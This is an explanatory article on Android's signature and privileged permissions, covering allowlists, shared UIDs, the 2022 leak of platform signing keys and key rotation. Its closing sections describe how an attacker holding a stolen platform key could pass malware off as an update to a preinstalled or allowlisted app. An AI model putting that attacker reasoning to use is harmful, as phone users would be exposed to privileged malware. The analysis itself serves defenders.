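# Android signature and privileged permissions: trusting software because of who made it

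## What are signature and privileged permissions, and why is the user not asked?

Android, Google's operating system for phones and other devices, uses permissions to limit what each app can do. For the permissions most people know, such as access to the camera or location, Android shows a dialog and the user allows or refuses. Signature and privileged permissions cover stronger powers, such as installing other software or configuring the network, and Android decides whether to grant them without asking the user. It grants a signature permission to an app signed with the same key as the software that defined the permission. A privileged permission can also go to an app that the device maker preinstalled in a special directory and listed for that permission. Either way, the decision depends on the app's provenance, meaning who signed it and who placed it on the device.

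### Isolation and signing

An Android app starts with few privileges. The system assigns each app its own user ID (UID) at installation and runs it in a separate process, which the Linux kernel at the core of the system isolates from all the others. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission. The attempt fails because the app's UID lacks the privileges. Device makers build their own versions of Android from the project's published code, and the project's compatibility rules require them to keep this isolation.

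Desktop systems traditionally gave a program all the powers of the logged-in user, so ransomware could encrypt every file that user could write to without breaking any system rule. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019), describing the design for Google in *The Android Platform Security Model*, contrast this with Android, which treats each app as a party with its own limited rights.

An app needs a permission, which is a named label, to reach beyond its sandbox. Any app can define one, and so can the system itself, which for this purpose is a package named `android`. An app requests a permission by listing it in its manifest, the file that describes the app to the system. When the app later calls a protected function, the software that receives the call checks whether the caller's UID holds the permission. The receiving software does this check because, according to the guide *Android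 permissions for system developers*, app code can't be trusted to enforce its own permissions.

Android uses signatures to tell one developer's apps from another's. Every developer signs an app with a secret key, and the app file carries a certificate with the matching public key. Developers generate both themselves, without needing anyone's permission. The Android Open Source Project explains that Android does not check app certificates with a certificate authority, which on the web vouches that a certificate belongs to a site's owner. When an app is first installed, Android accepts whatever key it was signed with. After that, it accepts updates only if they are signed with the same key or a successor key endorsed with the old one.

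Google has begun to add an outside check on whether an app can be installed in the normal way. Under its *Android developer verification* programme, developers prove their identity to Google and register their apps. Participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have applied it since 30 September 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout starts with seven distributors in January 2027 and expands over several months to every source of apps. Experienced users will still be able to install unregistered apps by a separate route. The programme departs considerably from the model of Mayrhofer and colleagues, whose five basic rules include freedom from central vetting. But verification plays no part in the certificate comparison that decides signature permissions, so developers don't gain any of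 those permissions by being verified.

### Protection levels

Whoever defines a permission gives it a protection level, which determines how the system grants it. A level consists of a base type and optional flags. Google's *permission element*, the reference page for app developers, defines the first three types below.

- `normal`: a low-risk permission, which the system grants at installation without asking.
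- `dangerous`: a permission that opens private data or control over the device, such as location or the microphone, and for which the app normally has to ask the user.
- `signature`: a permission that the system grants, without notifying the user, only to an app with the same certificate as the app that defined it.
- `internal`: a system-level type for which a matching certificate does not count, so that the flags alone decide who qualifies.

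Even a `normal` permission is useful. Apps must request internet access, for example, so anyone can list the apps on a device that can send data out.

The most important flag here is `privileged`. A permission at level `signature|privileged` goes to apps with the right certificate. Even without that certificate, a preinstalled app can get the permission if it is in the `priv-app` directory on the system image, the read-only software that a device ships with, and the maker has put it on an allowlist, a file that names which app may hold which permission.

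Older code and articles call the same combination `signatureOrSystem`. Google deprecated that name in API level 23, which came with Android 6.0. The name is misleading because only the privileged apps on the system image qualify, not all of them. Google advises ordinary developers not to use the combination, since plain `signature` serves most needs. The combination exists for when several vendors build apps into one system image and have to share particular features.

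### A fitness company and a phone's installer

A company might publish a running tracker and a coaching app that needs the tracker's records. The tracker's manifest defines a permission, say `com.example.tracker.permission.READ_RUNS`, at level `signature`, and attaches it to the component that provides the records. The coaching app's manifest requests that permission. When the user installs the coaching app, the system compares the two apps' certificates, finds that they match and grants the permission. The coaching app can then read the records from the tracker.

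A stranger's app can put the same request in its manifest, and it will install without trouble, but the system never grants the permission and the calls fail with a security error. Nor can the stranger take over the permission by defining another of the same name, because the system refuses to install an app that does so under a different certificate. The company's own two apps stay in separate sandboxes, so the coaching app gets the records and nothing else of the tracker's. (The company could choose a closer arrangement, in which both apps share one UID and one sandbox. Android allows that too, again only to apps with the same key.)

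If Android showed a dialog here, the user would be asked whether a company may share data between its own apps. The company could do that anyway through its servers, so refusing would give the user little protection. A refusal could still matter to someone who is willing to give running data to a fitness app but doesn't want the same company's insurance app to read it. Because Android grants the permission by comparing certificates, that person has no chance to object.

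More is at risk with the device maker's installer, which uses the `INSTALL_PACKAGES` permission to put other apps on the phone. The system package defines this permission at `signature|privileged`, so the signature check compares an app's certificate with the system's own. The key behind the system's certificate is called the platform key. Each device maker signs its own build of Android and so holds its own platform key. A maker can therefore write new apps that use the platform's signature permissions on its devices, but an independent developer usually cannot.

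*Android permissions for system developers* reproduces the system's record of one such installer, `com.android.packageinstaller`. Its UID is 10071, which falls in the range for ordinary apps, so it runs in a sandbox like any other app. Its permissions set it apart. It requests twelve and holds them all from installation, including permissions to delete apps, manage the device's user accounts, act across those accounts and change the switches that control other apps' access.

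Android requires the user's explicit consent before it installs code from an arbitrary source. Mayrhofer and colleagues also list package installation among the "special access" permissions, which an ordinary app cannot request through a dialog, so the user has to turn on the access in the settings. But Android never asks the user whether the maker's installer should have its permissions.

### The case for skipping consent

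Not asking the user needs some justification, because it conflicts with Android's own first principle. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a system of multi-party consent, in which an action goes ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. They allow for corner cases that need fewer parties to agree, including actions that involve only the user and the platform's services, with no additional app. The installer fits that exception, but an app from another company that the device maker chose to preinstall fits it much less well.

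The practical argument for not asking users is that they cannot judge these powers. Before Android 6.0, people had to accept an app's whole list of permissions when they installed it. Google dropped this after finding that they were in no position to decide then. The later dialogs appear while the app is running and depend on context. Someone who presses a button to find the nearest cash machine expects a request for location, and in the guide for system developers, the dialog confirms what the user already wants rather than offering a real choice. There is no moment when a user would expect a request for `INTERACT_ACROSS_USERS_FULL` or `USE_RESERVED_DISK`. More dialogs would also make people read each one less carefully. Mayrhofer and colleagues conclude that "the OS must not offload a difficult problem onto the user".

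This is a good argument against asking the user, but it doesn't justify granting the permission. A system that can't get a meaningful answer could also refuse, as Android does when an unrelated developer's app requests a signature permission.

One reason Android does not ask the user is that a phone needs some of these permissions to work. If the installer could not install anything, the phone could not take new apps, and if the network software could not configure the network, the phone could not go online. A dialog would therefore have only one workable answer. Android applies the same reasoning to a few permissions that normally require a dialog. When the device needs one for normal operation, the system can grant it so that the user can see it in the settings but cannot revoke it. However, this reason covers only the permissions that a working phone requires, and a maker can grant many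 more.

The remaining argument is that the user already trusts the maker with everything. The maker's software draws the dialog, records the answer and enforces it, so a user who suspects the maker gains nothing from tapping "deny". Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the platform, as a single entity, "may be considered omniscient", because it can access all data and controls every process.

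As a point about motives, this is hard to answer, because a malicious maker can defeat any dialog. But the same engineers prefer to treat the platform as many components that restrict one another, in a design that places as little trust as possible in the platform itself. A component that decodes media files, for instance, cannot reach resources that the user has not opened to it, even though it is part of the system. These limits matter even when the maker is honest, because honest makers still ship bugs, and every extra app with strong powers is another place where a bug becomes serious.

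Android also doesn't let device makers skip the user for everything. Its compatibility rules, in the Android Open Source Project's *9.1. Permissions* (the Android 12 edition), forbid makers from granting preinstalled apps the permissions that normally require a dialog, unless the app can obtain the user's consent before using them or is the default app for the task. The idea seems to be that apps need the user's agreement to access private data but not the device's inner workings. The line is blurry in practice. For example, Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, a reference list for security testers, puts reading voicemail and capturing the device's audio output under `signature`, though it would be odd to call either one part of the device's inner workings.

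### What a signature proves

All of this depends on matching certificates, but granting a permission on that basis assumes more than a match proves. A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The protection against alteration is strong. The original signing scheme left some of the file unprotected, but the scheme introduced in Android 7.0 covers the app's entire contents, including the ZIP metadata, so any change breaks the signature. If two apps have the same certificate, the same key signed both.

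A signature does not prove who holds the key, because the name in a self-made certificate is whatever its maker typed. The system also accepts the key it finds on first installation, so an attacker who intercepts a download can substitute an altered app signed with a different key. Mayrhofer and colleagues place this attack outside their model. The platform's certificate is better protected because it arrives with the system image, which the device checks for tampering. Even a genuine signature does not show whether the signer meant well or wrote good code.

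So a matching signature justifies letting an app install software without asking only if some further assumptions hold. One is that the key has stayed secret. Comparing certificates cannot distinguish the maker from a thief who has a copy of the key, so if the thief signed an app, Android would grant it the platform's signature permissions without asking the user.

Whoever holds the platform key also has to be careful about which apps to sign with it, because an app signed to get one signature permission can request all the others. For privileged permissions, the maker has to be careful about which apps to preinstall. Android doesn't restrict which apps a maker puts in the privileged directory, even third-party ones, so the guide for system developers discourages the `privileged` level unless further restrictions apply.

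The app also has to act only for its signer. The permission check uses the caller's UID, which doesn't show whether another app prompted the request. If an app with no permissions can get the installer to install something, the check succeeds because the installer holds `INSTALL_PACKAGES`. This can happen even if the installer's maker is honest and its signing key has never leaked. Security researchers call a program that can be used this way a confused deputy.

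## How does Android decide which apps qualify?

Android tests whether an app qualifies for each signature or privileged permission it requests, stores the result under the app's UID, and afterwards only looks up that result. The device maker controls most of what the tests depend on, because it holds the platform key, chooses the apps on the system image and writes the allowlists. An app's developer controls little beyond their own signing key and the permission requests in the manifest.

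### The order of the tests

The system starts by finding the package that defined the permission: the running tracker for `READ_RUNS`, the system package for `INSTALL_PACKAGES`.

If the base type is `signature`, the system then compares certificates. Zhang's *Add signature permission allowlist*, a change Google made to Android's code for version 15, includes this test. An app passes if it shares a signer with the package that defined the permission. An earlier signer can count if a developer has since replaced its key. An app also passes if its certificate matches the platform's, even when another company defined the permission.

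So if a phone maker's own health app requested `READ_RUNS`, Android would grant it. In principle the fitness company loses nothing, because the maker could access the data anyway. But a developer who picks `signature` to keep a permission inside the company also makes it available to the phone maker's platform-signed apps.

An app that fails the comparison may still qualify through one of the permission's flags. Besides `privileged`, these are the ones that matter most here:

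- `preinstalled` admits any app on the system image, whatever its directory.
- `knownSigner` admits apps from other signers whose certificates the permission's definition names.
- `role` admits an app to which the system has assigned a particular job.
- `development` lets anyone who connects a computer to the device grant the permission with a typed command. The guide for system developers strongly discourages this flag, because it removes any guarantee the permission would otherwise give.

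Apart from a couple of special cases, Android accepts flags only on `signature` and `internal` permissions. For example, it rejects a definition that adds `privileged` to a `normal` permission.

According to *Android permissions for system developers*, an app needs to satisfy only one of the levels attached to a permission. That is nearly right, but the code contains an exception. Chen's *Rename checkPrivilegedPermissionAllowlist()*, which documents this part of the code, treats the privileged allowlist as a separate condition. The decision has this form:

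```
grant = (the privileged allowlist permits it, or does not apply)
        AND (the certificate qualifies, or a flag qualifies)
```

The allowlist applies only when an app in the privileged directory requests a permission with the `privileged` flag. For any other app, the first condition counts as met, and Android decides based on the certificate and flags.

A platform-signed installer in `priv-app` therefore needs an allowlist entry for `INSTALL_PACKAGES` even though its certificate matches. If the maker moved it to an ordinary system directory, the certificate alone would be enough. Google built the allowlist to control what an app gains from being in the privileged directory, and an app outside that directory gains nothing from its location.

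### The privileged allowlist

According to the Android Open Source Project, device makers had little control before Android 8.0 over which privileged permissions an app in the privileged directory received. A maker that put a partner's backup app there to give it one permission had no good way to withhold the others. This mattered in practice because makers commonly install third-party apps as privileged.

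Since Android 8.0, makers have been able to spell out the grants in XML files under `/etc/permissions`. An entry for an invented backup app might look like this:

```xml
<permissions>
  <privapp-permissions package="com.example.partnerbackup">
    <permission name="android.permission.BACKUP"/>
    <deny-permission name="android.permission.INTERACT_ACROSS_USERS"/>
  </privapp-permissions>
</permissions>
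```

The `permission` line allows the app backup access, and the `deny-permission` line denies it permission to act across the device's user accounts. The project's own sample file denies the same permission to the app that receives emergency broadcasts but allows it four others.

An entry identifies the app by package name and contains no certificate. This is reasonable for a preinstalled app because the maker put it on the system image, and the signature check on updates keeps someone else from replacing it.

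The allowlist file must also be on the same partition as the app whose permissions it grants or denies. A system image consists of several partitions, which are separate sections of storage that can come from different suppliers. Up to Android 8.1, privileged apps could be only on `/system`, but Android 9 also allowed them on `/product` and `/vendor`. An entry on `/vendor` has no effect on an app on `/product`. Zhang applies the same separation to the newer Android 15 list and explains in the code that a file on the vendor partition should not be able to grant permissions to apps on the system partition, or the reverse.

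If an entry is missing from the list on Android 8.0, the app doesn't get the permission, even though it is in `priv-app`. From Android 9 onwards, a missing entry stops the device from starting, so the maker has to enter either `permission` or `deny-permission` for every privileged permission that the list covers and a privileged app requests.

Refusing to start because of a missing entry in a file is drastic, but the people who encounter this should be engineers with test devices. While preparing a new device, they can turn on a logging mode, which records each missing entry and lets the device keep working. Once the list is complete, they switch to enforcement.

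Rule C-0-2 of the Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules forbids makers from selling a phone with logging mode still on. Under the Android 12 edition, makers may grant permissions with the `privileged` flag only to apps preinstalled in the privileged path, and only those permissions the maker has explicitly allowed for each app.

C-0-2 requires the list but doesn't determine what goes on it. A maker could list every privileged permission that every partner requests and still comply. For particular permissions, Google can set a tighter limit through the compliance tests that each new system image must pass. The guide for system developers includes a sample test that fails if any app outside a short list of package names holds a given permission. When a permission has such a test, the maker can't admit another app just by editing its own XML file.

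The list also has a gap, because Android's code requires an entry only for privileged permissions that the `android` package defines, not for new ones that a maker's own app defines under another package.

An app can receive a privileged permission only if the version on the system image requested it. A partner therefore can't ship an app with the phone and gain new privileged permissions for it through a later update, but it can change what the app does with the permissions it already has.

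### Known signers and roles

A company can't use the privileged directory for an app that doesn't exist yet when the phone leaves the factory. Android 12 introduced known signers for this case. The package that defines the permission adds the `knownSigner` flag and lists certificate digests (short fingerprints) in the `knownCerts` attribute. According to Android Developers' *Define a custom app permission*, the system grants the permission if the requesting app's current signer, or any earlier signer in its proven line of keys, matches one of the digests.

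The fitness company could use this to let a treadmill manufacturer's app read the running records after an ordinary download from a store. It would put the digest of the manufacturer's certificate in the definition of `READ_RUNS`. Neither company would have to sign the other's app or share a key. Device makers can do the same with permissions their own software defines. Android now also uses known signers in deciding which AI agents may operate other apps.

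A `knownCerts` entry is in one respect broader than an entry in the XML allowlist, because it identifies a signer rather than a single app. Any app that the treadmill manufacturer signs with the matching key can request the permission, so the fitness company is trusting the manufacturer to be careful about all of them.

Roles instead depend on what an app is for. Android 10 introduced roles, which the Android Open Source Project describes as unique names within the system that carry certain requirements and privileges. Zhang's *Add role as a new permission protection flag* connects roles to protection levels, so that the system can grant and revoke a permission through a role.

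Google has deprecated the older single-purpose flags, each of which needed its own rule in the package manager. For example, `MANAGE_DOCUMENTS`, a permission for handling access to documents, used to have the level `signature|documenter`, where `documenter` was a flag made for that one job. A copy of the code published by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, shows that Google replaced this level with `signature|role`.

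With `signature|role`, a platform-signed app qualifies by its certificate even without the role. The `internal` level, which Google added in Zhang's *Add internal as a new permission protection level*, doesn't accept the certificate, so engineers can define a permission that only the holder of a role can get. The guide for system developers recommends considering roles instead of signature, preinstalled and privileged permissions because roles restrict more tightly which apps qualify.

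A role limits a permission to apps that do a certain job, but the maker may still choose which app does it. Makers can configure the default roles in the system's settings files, and the user assigns only some roles.

### Platform-signed apps from outside the system image

A device maker can also sign another company's app with the platform key without preinstalling it. Companies that manage fleets of work phones have relied on this. The maker signs the management vendor's app, and customers install it later on their phones. Before the change, such an app received all the system-level permissions available on the device, according to Bayton's *What's new (so far) for enterprise in Android 15* (2024).

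Android 15 adds a second allowlist for these apps. The Android Open Source Project calls them platform-signed "nonsystem" apps, meaning that they are not on the system image. For each platform signature permission that such an app needs, the maker now has to write an entry:

```xml
<permissions>
  <signature-permissions package="com.example.fleetagent">
    <permission name="android.permission.INSTALL_PACKAGES"/>
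  </signature-permissions>
</permissions>
```

If the entry is missing, the system treats the app as though it lacked the platform's signature, but only for that permission. The app still installs and runs, and it can still get the permission by another route, such as a role. The system writes a warning to the device's log so the vendor can find out which permissions the app has lost.

Zhang's code exempts preinstalled apps by automatically accepting every platform signature permission that the version on the system image requested. If an update to one of these apps requests a new one, the maker has to add an entry for it to the list. The exemption leaves much of the original problem in place, because a platform-signed app on the system image can still request far more signature permissions than it needs.

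Debuggable builds, which engineers use for testing, are also exempt. On these builds the system logs the warning but can still grant the permission, so a vendor that tests only on such a build might see everything work and then find features failing on customers' phones.

Android's code grants a `signature|privileged` permission based on the certificate alone, so even a downloaded app can have one. This conflicts with a literal reading of C-0-2, which reserves permissions with the `privileged` flag for apps in the privileged directory. Yet the text of C-0-2 states that the Android project's own implementation complies. In practice, then, the rule restricts apps that qualify by location. Before Android 15, no equivalent list restricted apps from outside the system image that qualified by platform signature.

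### Shared user IDs

Without a further change, apps could easily have avoided the signature allowlist, because Android stores permissions by UID. Apps can request a shared UID through the `android:sharedUserId` attribute in their manifests, and apps with the same UID share one set of permissions. In the code that Chen documents, when several packages under one UID request a permission, only one of them has to qualify.

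A later change, Gangu's *Update policy to revoke permission when purpose validation fails*, follows the same principle. Apps built for Android 17 must declare a valid purpose before they can have certain `normal` permissions. If several apps share a UID, one valid declaration covers all of them. Google made the rule this lenient to avoid breaking existing apps.

Sharing a UID has much larger consequences for the platform than for the fitness company's two apps, because the `android` package uses a shared UID, `android.uid.system`, according to its manifest in the Android Open Source Project. A platform-signed app that joined this UID would share the system's own permissions and would not need entries in the signature allowlist.

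Android 15 therefore adds another list, which the Android Open Source Project's *Platform-signed shared UID allowlist* describes. It covers platform-signed apps from outside the system image that try to join a UID used by platform-signed apps. The maker puts the entry in a different directory, `/etc/sysconfig`, and pairs the app with the UID it may join:

```xml
<config>
  <allow-package-shareduid package="com.example.fleetagent"
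                           shareduid="android.uid.system"/>
</config>
```

Android will not install an app that is missing from this list, whereas an app missing from the signature allowlist installs and loses only the unlisted permissions. Debuggable builds are again exempt, so the app can still be tested on them. A maker has to be much more sparing with this list, since one line can give an app what would otherwise take many separate entries.

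### Four apps compared

The table shows the results of these tests for two permissions defined by the system package, one at plain `signature` and one at `signature|privileged`. The results are for a phone sold to the public, with allowlists enforced, and for apps that have their own UIDs and don't qualify through a role, a known signer or any other flag.

| App | Plain `signature` permission | `signature\|privileged` permission |
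|---|---|---|
| Maker's platform-signed app, preinstalled in `priv-app` | Granted, with no entry needed | Granted if the privileged allowlist permits it |
| Partner's app, preinstalled in `priv-app` with the partner's own signature | Refused, because the certificate does not match | Granted if the privileged allowlist on the same partition permits it |
| Platform-signed app that the user installs from a file, Android 14 or earlier | Granted | Granted |
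| The same app on Android 15 or later | Granted only if the signature allowlist names the app and the permission | Granted only if the signature allowlist names the app and the permission |
| Ordinary app from a store | Refused | Refused |

The third row shows why Google had reason to act. On Android 14, the privileged allowlist made the rules stricter for apps that the maker shipped on the system image than for apps that it only signed. A newly installed platform-signed app could get both permissions without an allowlist entry, while the maker's own installer on the system image needed an entry for one of them.

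That was a particular problem because platform keys can leak, as several did in 2022. On Android 15, signing a new app with a stolen key no longer gets it platform signature permissions if its name isn't on the list. A stolen key can still be misused, because the list identifies apps by name and exempts the permissions that preinstalled apps already request.

### What device-management vendors lost

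Before Android 15 was released, Bayton, an independent specialist in Android for businesses, predicted problems. He estimated that most vendors of device-management software and several other business products used platform signatures, and he advised vendors to start checking the new log warnings immediately.

The vendors' own notices support this. SOTI warns that its older management agent and a plugin for its newer one now need entries in the device's firmware for both permissions and shared UIDs. Without them, installation can fail, devices may not enrol with the management service, and important features may stop working. SOTI tells customers to consult its staff before upgrading.

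42Gears, another vendor, lists 38 functions, across two products, that could break on devices whose makers have not added its apps. Some are minor, such as controlling dark mode, but others are central to managing a work device: unlocking it remotely, blocking apps, restricting USB access and disabling hardware keys.

How much a customer can recover depends heavily on the device maker. According to 42Gears, Zebra's tools offer substitutes for 36 of the 38 functions, and Datalogic's for 10. These substitutes mostly work through an app from the device maker, which accepts settings from the management service. That app keeps the system permissions, and the vendor can ask only for the settings the maker has chosen to offer.

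These are support notices warning customers about possible failures, so they don't show how many devices lost anything. 42Gears expects minimal impact on devices enrolled in Android's fully managed mode, which gives a management app official control over a company's device. Most of its functions remain available there. This suggests that vendors were using the platform signature for many tasks that Android already let them do with narrower powers, although fully managed mode evidently doesn't cover everything.

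The vendors can't fix the remaining failures alone. The allowlists are part of the system image, so each device maker has to add the entries and release new firmware for the affected devices. 42Gears advises customers to postpone Android 15 until their device maker has confirmed the entries. Customers who follow this advice keep their features but stay on a version of Android in which a platform-signed app can get every signature permission it requests.

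## What happens when a signing key leaks or the signature check fails?

When a thief signs malware with a stolen platform key, Android's certificate comparison works as designed, so there is no bug to fix. The phone maker has to get its phones to stop trusting the key, which is difficult after it has sold them.

Android's protection has also failed when no key was stolen. Bugs in the signature check have let attackers change an app while keeping its valid signature, and some device makers signed parts of the system with keys that anyone could download.

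### The 2022 leak

On 11 November 2022, Łukasz Siewierski, a malware analyst at Google, filed a report with the Android Partner Vulnerability Initiative, through which Google publishes security problems in device makers' versions of Android. Google made the report public on 30 November. According to the security firm Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022), the report listed ten platform certificates and fingerprints of malware signed with the matching keys. The signing keys had leaked, though most press coverage spoke of leaked certificates, which were never secret because every phone contains its maker's.

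According to Google, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*, malware signed with the platform certificate could share the system's user ID, `android.uid.system`. It would then get the system's permissions, including access to user data, without requesting them one by one.

The user still had to install the malware. Chainguard, which sells tools for securing software supply chains, considers this lucky in *Principles for secure software distribution*, because most people get their apps only from Google Play. But an attacker could disguise the malware as an update to an app already on the phone. The news site 9to5Google reports that Samsung had signed its Bixby assistant with a leaked key on at least some phones. An attacker could add malware to Bixby and sign it with the same key, and Android would install it over the original.

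Rapid7 notes that phone makers sign system updates with different keys, so the thieves could not use the leaked ones to push a fake update.

Google's report did not name the makers. Journalists identified some by looking up the malware on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and often shows whose certificate they carry. 9to5Google lists Samsung, LG, the chip company MediaTek, Revoview, and szroco, which makes the Onn tablets sold by Walmart. Some of the ten keys remained unidentified, and Chainguard found no public list of the affected models.

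The malware was fairly ordinary. After a quick analysis, Rapid7 classed the samples as adware, which makes money by showing unwanted advertisements. That seems too narrow, since SC Media's *Malware apps signed with Android platform certificates* also mentions programs that steal information or download further malware, and Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into systems. Even so, Erick Galinkin of Rapid7 said in IT Brew's *Danger of leaked platform certificates raises questions about security for Android phones* (2023) that attackers had not yet used the certificates to install damaging spyware.

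### Google's and Samsung's replies

Google said that the makers acted promptly once it told them about the keys. It also added detection of the malware to Play Protect, its malware scanner for phones, and to the Build Test Suite, which scans makers' system images. Google said it had no indication that the malware was ever on Google Play.

These measures help against known malware, but recognising ten samples doesn't stop a phone from trusting an eleventh signed with the same key. Only the makers' own measures could prevent that, and Google did not describe them. flyingpenguin questioned the report's assurance that all affected parties had taken steps to "minimize the user impact", and asked readers whether anyone had informed them.

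It is also unclear when Google first warned the makers. 9to5Google dates the report to May 2022, six months before the filing date that Rapid7 gives. Both could be right if Google contacted the makers in May and wrote the public entry in November.

Membrey, chief engineer for VPN technologies at ExpressVPN, quotes Samsung as saying that it had issued security patches since 2016 "upon being made aware of the issue". The statement, which also appears in Android Central's *Leaked Android certificates left millions of smartphones vulnerable to malware*, adds that there had been no known security incidents. VirusTotal had scanned some of the malware as early as 2016, so Samsung appears to have known of a problem with its key for about six years.

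Yet 9to5Google checked APKMirror, an archive of Android apps, and found that Samsung apps from the few days before its article were still signed with some of the leaked keys.

This looks negligent, but Samsung may have kept the old key to support phones already in use. Those phones would not install an app signed with an entirely new key as an update, or grant it platform permissions. If so, they also still trusted the key the thieves had.

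Samsung's claim of no known incidents is hard to assess because neither its statement nor Google's gives the number of infected phones. The signed malware existed, so Samsung presumably meant that it knew of no phones harmed by it.

### How the keys got out

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how the keys leaked. In *Samsung, MediaTek, and other Android platform certs were leaked*, Cimpanu (2022) leaves open whether attackers broke into the makers' systems or insiders leaked the keys. Google asked each maker to investigate, but none of the public replies gives a cause.

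The quality of the malware is the best available clue to how widely the keys had spread. Rapid7 would normally attribute malware signed with a platform key to a government, because such keys are hard to get and very valuable. But a government would be unlikely to waste one on advertisements, so Rapid7 infers that the keys may have been widely available, perhaps changing hands among ordinary criminals. This is plausible, but it rests on ten samples, and a careful attacker with the same keys would have tried to keep their malware out of such a collection.

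The number of leaked keys is equally uncertain. Google found these ten because someone used them to sign malware that researchers could examine. Galinkin told IT Brew that there was no way to know whether others had leaked.

To deal with stolen keys, Chainguard proposes recording every Android app signature in a public log and having phones refuse any app whose signature is missing from it. A thief using a stolen key would then have to log the signature, and the maker could find it by comparing the log with its own list of releases. Android already had a log for binaries in 2022, but Chainguard says few people used it. A log would not stop the first malicious app, but it would show roughly when the thefts began.

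### Why a platform key is hard to replace

Google told the affected makers to rotate their keys, which means generating a new pair and no longer using the old one. Rotating a platform key involves much more than signing the next app with the new key.

The certificate a phone checks signatures against is part of its system package, on the read-only system image. To change it, the maker has to build a new image with the system package signed by the new key, re-sign the apps that depend on the platform signature, test the image and send it to each model. Chainguard adds that vendors may first have to re-sign existing platform releases, and that users then have to install the update. If the maker has also signed apps for device-management vendors, those vendors' customers need new copies of the apps too.

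A phone that never receives the new image keeps trusting the old key. Its owner can avoid installing apps from unknown sources and hope that Play Protect recognises any malware. 9to5Google advised people whose phones no longer get regular security updates to buy a newer phone, which is sensible but expensive.

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate it has issued and tell web browsers not to accept it. Android apps have no equivalent authority that could tell phones to stop accepting a platform certificate. Cimpanu writes that the makers worked with Google to revoke and rotate the leaked certificates, but in practice these changes reach a phone through a system update.

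A certificate authority would help with revocation, but attackers could target it too. In April 2026 an attacker contacted customer support at DigiCert, which issues certificates for signing software, and sent a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. DigiCert's incident report says security software blocked four attempts, but a fifth infected a support analyst's computer. The attacker then obtained code-signing certificates in the names of several customers without stealing any customer's signing key. These certificates had nothing to do with Android, where an attacker would gain little from a certificate that merely carried a maker's name.

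Google also urged makers to sign fewer apps with the platform key. Fewer people and build systems then handle the key, though this doesn't protect a key that has already leaked. If a maker has to replace the key, it also has fewer apps to re-sign.

### Key rotation for apps

Android 9 introduced a way for an app to change its signing key and keep its identity. According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3*, the app file contains a chain of the certificates the app has used, oldest first. The holder of each key signs the next certificate in the chain.

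Suppose the fitness company signed its running tracker with key A and wants to move to key B. It uses A to sign B's certificate, includes the chain A → B in the new version and signs that version with B. A phone with the old tracker can check that the holder of A approved B, so it accepts the update. Other apps can also trust B wherever they trusted A.

The new version can let the old key keep certain capabilities. The e Foundation's copy of the Android code lists the first three below, and the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1* discusses the last:

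- `INSTALLED_DATA` lets the new version take over the data of an installed copy signed with the old key.
- `SHARED_USER_ID` lets apps signed with the old key share a UID with the new version.
- `PERMISSION` lets apps signed with the old key receive signature permissions that the new version defines.
- Rollback lets an update signed with the old key replace the new version.

These capabilities make a planned change easier. If the company moves the tracker to B before it moves its coaching app, `PERMISSION` lets the coaching app keep reading the running records. But if a thief has A, the thief's app can read them too. To prevent that, the company would have to move the coaching app to B first, and then release a tracker that denies `PERMISSION` to A. The coaching app would then stop working for anyone who updated only the tracker.

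Rollback is even riskier, because a thief with A could sign an update that replaces the version signed with B. The Android Open Source Project says that allowing this defeats the purpose of rotation. Developers still had a reason to allow it before Android 12, because until that release the system's feature for undoing a faulty update could not otherwise return to a version signed with A.

Key rotation can't show which successor to a leaked key is legitimate. The company signs with the old key, A, to prove that the new key, B, should replace it, and a thief who has A can do the same for their own key. A phone that already has the version signed with B will reject the thief's update because its chain doesn't include B, provided that A has no rollback capability. But a phone that still has the version signed with A would accept whichever successor reached it first. The company therefore has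 to get its update onto phones before the thief does, and it can't revoke A on phones that don't install the update.

Phones running Android 8.1 or earlier do not recognise the new key. They ignore the v3 signature and check an older one, so an app that supports those phones needs a signature made with A. Android 13 introduced version 3.1 of the scheme, partly because of bugs in how earlier releases handled rotation. By default, Google's signing library now applies a rotated key only from Android 13 onwards, and phones with Android 12 or earlier keep using the original. This default is cautious for a routine change, but a developer whose key has been stolen should probably override it, since otherwise the stolen key remains the app's accepted key on all those phones.

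Yuriy Yuliskov develops SmartTube, a YouTube player for Android televisions. In November 2025, he had to deal with a compromised signing key and malicious code that had reached users. He abandoned the key and released the app under a new identifier. Android treats that as a different app, so existing users had to find and install the replacement themselves. This was inconvenient, but it prevented anyone from using the old key to sign an update to the new app.

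Key rotation can help a device maker in the same way when it changes its platform key. The new system package can recognise apps signed with the new key and deny permissions and shared UIDs to apps signed with the old one. But the maker has to deliver that package in an update, so rotation doesn't help phones that no longer get updates.

Android 17 adds a signing scheme that could make a single stolen key less useful, although Google designed it to guard against quantum computers, which might one day break conventional signing algorithms. Under the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2*, a developer signs each app with two new keys, one conventional and one meant to resist quantum computers, and needs both to update the app. After the 2022 leak, Chainguard recommended requiring two signatures so that an attacker would need more than one stolen key.

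For now, the protection is incomplete. Apps also need an ordinary signature so that older phones can install them. Google advises developers to leave the original key's rollback capability in place until the new scheme has proved stable, and then to remove it. Until they remove it, a thief with only the original key can still replace the app. A developer who keeps both new keys on the same computer may also lose both at once.

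### The 2022 malware on Android 15

Google's allowlists in Android 15 would have blocked the simplest use of the leaked keys. One of the 2022 samples had the package name `com.russian.signato.renewis`, which a phone maker is unlikely to have put on any list. If the sample asked to join `android.uid.system`, an Android 15 phone that still used the leaked platform key would refuse to install it. Otherwise, the phone would install it without the platform signature permissions. In either case, the attacker would gain little more from the leaked key than from a newly generated one.

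One better option for an attacker who knew about the lists would be to replace a preinstalled app, as in the Bixby example. Because preinstalled apps are exempt, a malicious update would inherit every platform signature permission that the original had requested. Someone may have had this in mind with the 2022 samples, because one is named `com.sec.android.musicplayer`, which looks like the name of a Samsung app. If a phone had a preinstalled app with exactly that name, signed with the leaked key, Android would treat the malware as an update to that app.

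An attacker with the platform key could also sign a program that uses the name of an app on the maker's list, such as a device-management vendor's agent, and claim that app's permissions.

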